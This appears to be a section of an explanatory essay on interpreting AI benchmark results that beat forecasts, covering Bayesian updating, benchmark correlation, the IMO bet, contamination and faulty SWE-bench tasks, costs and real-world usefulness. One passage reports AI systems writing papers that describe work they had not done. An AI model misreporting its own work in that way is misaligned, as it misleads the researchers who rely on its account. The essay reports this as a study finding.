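Here is an example with invented numbers. Before a result arrives, a reader gives a 70% chance that AI progress is slow and the test is as hard as it looks, a 15% chance that progress is fast, and a 15% chance that progress is slow but the test is easier than it looks. AI then scores far above the forecast. The reader thinks a score that high had a 3% chance in the first case and a 40% chance in each of the other two. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies each case's starting probability by the chance of the score in that case, then divides each product by the total of all three.

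| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Fast progress | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.43 |
| Soft test | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.43 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.141 | |

The result was about 13 times as probable under fast progress as under slow progress with a sound test. This likelihood ratio almost triples the probability of fast progress here. But the result was equally probable under fast progress and a soft test, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Progress is also slow under the soft-test hypothesis, so the total probability of slow progress is still 57%.

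The 3% has to be the reader's own estimate, which may differ from the forecasters'. If the forecasters started from an out-of-date record, a result that looked almost impossible to them might have had a 15% chance even with slow progress. Using 15% instead of 3%, the reader ends up at 47% for slow progress and 27% for each of the other possibilities. Lenient resolution rules also raise the chance of a high score under slow progress. If the best of several attempts counts, a high score is more likely however fast AI is improving.

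### What a second test adds

Suppose AI also scores far above the forecast on a second test that doesn't share the first one's weakness. This might have a 40% chance of happening if progress is fast, but only a 3% chance under the other two hypotheses, because the first test's weakness doesn't help AI on the second. The probability of fast progress would then rise from 43% to 91%. If AI doesn't score far above the forecast on the second test, the probability of fast progress falls to 31%, and a weakness in the first test becomes the most likely explanation, at 51%.

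More tests with the same weakness as the first would not show whether high scores came from fast progress or from that weakness, because either could produce the same high scores on every test.

A second test in another subject may not be enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for separate patterns in models' scores and found one large one, which it calls general capability. A second, borderline pattern was being good at acting as an agent but bad at images and mathematics, which is typical of Anthropic's Claude. The rest looked like noise. A more informative second test would use new, unpublished tasks that companies don't compete on, with people judging the results. The laboratory trial with novices checked the virology test in this way, and AI helped much less there than experts had expected from the test scores.

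### Why five beaten forecasts are not five pieces of evidence

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks Zhu studied, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. (A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as how long it may reason, so one model can appear several times.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies used data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the second result is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

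Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* uses separate data and gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Suppose the errors in n forecasts all have the same variance and the same correlation ρ with one another. The average error is then as precise as the average of

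n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.73, that is 5/3.92, or about 1.3. With ten forecasts it is still only 1.3, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.73, or about 1.4.

Forecast errors are probably less correlated than scores. Much of the correlation between scores comes from newer models being better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for half of the variation in the leading factor. Forecasters already expect newer models to be better, so that part of the correlation shouldn't carry over to their errors. The AI Digest respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified in the same year, which would be unusual if errors were almost perfectly correlated. If the correlation between errors were 0.5, five forecasts would provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent ones.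 If it were 0.2, they would provide as much as 2.8.

### The odds on Olympiad gold

Even a very surprising event may barely favour one person's views over another's. In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. He later decided to treat Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

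In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold standard. It worked under the same conditions as the human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to the company's announcement, which Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes. Both men had thought this unlikely. The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour was

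0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of 67% and Christiano's 33%. If no AI had reached gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or 1.1. The Olympiad result likewise favours the XPT's domain experts, who gave it a probability of 8.6%, over its superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, by a factor of 3.7.

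Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if AI won, and suggested that he state a higher probability beforehand. If Yudkowsky had said 80%, the factor would have been ten. A higher probability would also have given Christiano more credit if AI failed.

Updating by a factor of two may still be too much. One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and said it would be reasonable not to update much.

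He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) might rise from 25% to 40%. That would change the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, again a factor of two. He thought the result would provide little evidence about whether trends can be extrapolated, because there was hardly any trend in this case, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. The two men disagreed about those larger questions but couldn't find a better short-range test. When the result came, one reader admitted to having lost track of what the original disagreement was.

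The resolution rules nearly changed the result here too. The contest they had been discussing required developers to release their AI publicly before the Olympiad began, so OpenAI's unreleased model would not have counted. Yudkowsky had noticed this requirement and said his forecast was only about whether the ability would exist.

### Misses in points and misses in time

A report may describe the same miss as "ten points too low" or "ten months too late". The two are linked by how fast the forecasters expected scores to rise:

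miss in time ≈ miss in points ÷ expected points per month.

The time misses below come from drawing straight lines between each group's forecasts for successive dates.

| Forecast | Miss in points | Miss in time |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind on MATH, June 2022 | 37.6 | 35 months |
| LEAP experts on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 9.7 | 10 months |
| LEAP experts on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | At least 19 | About 5 years |

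LEAP's experts missed the LiveCodeBench Pro score by half as many points as Hypermind's participants missed the MATH score, but their error was much larger measured in time. They had expected the score on hard problems to rise by less than five points a year after 2026, so a few extra solved problems put the result years ahead of their forecast.

Neither score points nor months measure ability directly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Indexes that combine many benchmarks have the same problem, because the size of an index point depends on the assumptions behind the index, as with IQ. But a month means the same thing on every test, so misses measured in months are easier to compare, provided the reader also knows how slow the predicted progress was.

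### Which forecasts people hear about

News reports and blog posts usually cover the forecasts that failed most dramatically. In the worked example, suppose the forecasters had made ten forecasts on independent tests and the reader heard only about the worst miss. If progress is slow, the chance that at least one of ten results is a 3% surprise is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%.

If progress is fast, or if all ten tests are soft, the chance of at least one such score is more than 99%. With these figures in place of 3% and 40%, the probability of slow progress after the result is 38% instead of 15%, and the probability of fast progress is 31% instead of 43%. The same score is much weaker evidence when someone has picked it out of ten.

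This applies to the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four AI results (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad) out of 38 resolved questions on several subjects. Readers can check how typical those four are because the institute also published the wider accuracy figures, but someone who saw only the four results could not. Prieto avoided this problem by analysing all 69 clearly resolved questions in the Metaculus tournament, and still found that benchmark forecasts were too low on average.

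Forecasts that hold get less attention, and a single one is usually weaker evidence. If AI had not produced the surprising score in the worked example, the probability of slow progress would have risen only from 70% to 79%, because the reader already expected slow progress. Several such results would raise it further. A reader who ignores forecasts that hold will drift towards believing in fast progress, whatever the actual pace.

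A correct forecast of fast progress is evidence of fast progress, even though the result surprised nobody. The AI Digest respondents expected the FrontierMath record to rise from 2% to 40% in a year, and it did. But a correct forecast of a score doesn't show that the forecasters were right about what the score means. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A good RE-Bench score therefore doesn't show that AI can automate AI research.

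Some results are also equally likely under rival views. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists expectations shared by people who think AI will soon transform the world and people who think it will spread slowly, like other technologies. One is that existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028. Because both groups expect this, saturation by then would be little evidence for either view over the other.

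### Leaked answers and faulty tests

If a model has seen a benchmark's answers during training (contamination, as researchers call it), its score partly measures memory. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to this because its problems come from public software projects, and companies train models on those projects' code and release notes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a search for contamination in three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI used another model, GPT-5, to prompt each of them for up to 15 turns per problem, trying to elicit details that the tested model should not have been able to give. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem description. Google's model did so when given only a task's ID.

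OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, most often tests that required a particular implementation the problem description didn't mention. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%.

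This changes the explanation for the AI Digest respondents' overestimate. Epoch AI had put the share of flawed problems at 5–10%, too few to explain why the record stopped at 80.9%. On OpenAI's figures, a model could reach only 84% by solving fair problems alone, which is below the median forecast of 88%. A model can exceed 84% if it remembers the expected answers to problems with faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth about six points on the whole benchmark. Contamination was raising scores while faulty tests were lowering them, and the published score doesn't show the size of either effect.

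Scores have risen much faster on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* now estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Some have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes, and a model may pass others by luck or from memory. Even without those 10 points, the score would have tripled, so broken tasks can't explain most of the rise.

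Companies can also train towards a test without seeing its answers. Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. A model that has practised thousands of similar software repairs may really be good at them, but its score is not a fair sample of its ability across all programming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tests with new questions every month and hidden question sets under strict access controls. It also advises policymakers to compare several imperfect measures instead of searching for a definitive one.

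### What a solved task costs

Benchmark scores are often reported without costs, though a model that solves a problem for $5 is far more useful than one that needs $500. In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but at 52 times the total cost. If a forecast had no cost limit, ProofCouncil's score would count as the record. That is reasonable for measuring what AI can do at any price, but the cheaper system's score is more relevant to what a typical mathematician will use.

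Costs at OpenAI are also rising. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. At the October rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000. The heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day. These totals don't show whether the cost per task rose, because researchers may have been giving AI more tasks.

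### Whether scores track usefulness

SWE-bench Verified provides some of the best evidence that scores overstate usefulness. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), they would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the automatic tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. But the AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what AI can do.

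Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of change in society.

One of their reasons comes from a test of whether AI can do research by itself. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the researchers gave AI agents six days to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor data, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead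 of changing direction. Neither agent used even half of its budget, so money was not the obstacle.

The test was small and had obvious sources of bias, which the researchers acknowledge. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development.

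A larger test supports the same conclusion. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and about 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because the AI described work it hadn't done. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with it on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases.

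These results show a gap at one point in time. To show that the gap is growing, someone would have to repeat the same open-ended tests with newer models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

AI also seems to be improving on real work, according to OpenAI's own figures. TechRadar reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did not always do better on work that is easier to check. Software is usually easier to check than writing, but they succeeded at only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, compared with 69% of communication tasks. The communication tasks may have been easier, though. OpenAI is also judging its own product, and it says that work that looks finished can contain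 errors that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Revenue provides another kind of evidence. Todd notes that in AI 2027, one of the most aggressive scenarios, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch thinks its survey results largely support him, with revenue as a possible exception. Mathematics is a clearer exception, since AI went from high test scores to solving the Navier–Stokes problem within a year.

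Benchmarks designed to resemble paid work don't settle whether test scores are a good guide to paid work itself. Zhu found that four of them correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and formed no separate group. This could mean that academic scores are a decent guide to paid work, or that the work-like benchmarks mostly measure the same thing as academic tests. A model with several factors predicted the work-like scores slightly better than a single general index did, but the advantage reversed under some statistical methods. Zhu did not measure economic results outside the tests.

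AI can also be very useful for part of a job without speeding up the whole job much. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI makes half of a job a hundred times faster, the whole job becomes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 90% of the job by the same amount, the whole job becomes about nine times as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan call this effect Amdahl's law, and they expect the slow parts to limit the overall speed-up. People who expect explosive progress think AI will take over most of those parts too. Scores on easily checked tasks can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the rest of the work.

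### Checks for a reader

Someone who reads that AI has beaten the forecasts can ask:

- Does the announced score match the question that people forecast, including the version of the test, the tools and the number of attempts?
- Where did the result fall in the forecast distribution? Half of all results should beat an honest median.
- What record did the forecasters start from, and was it up to date?
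- How many other forecasts did the same people make, and how did those turn out?
- If AI beat several forecasts, did one new model beat them all?
- Could the model have seen the answers, and how many of the test's problems are faulty?
- What did each solved task cost?
- Has AI also done well on new, unpublished tasks of a different kind, or in actual work?
- How likely would the result have been if progress were slow?
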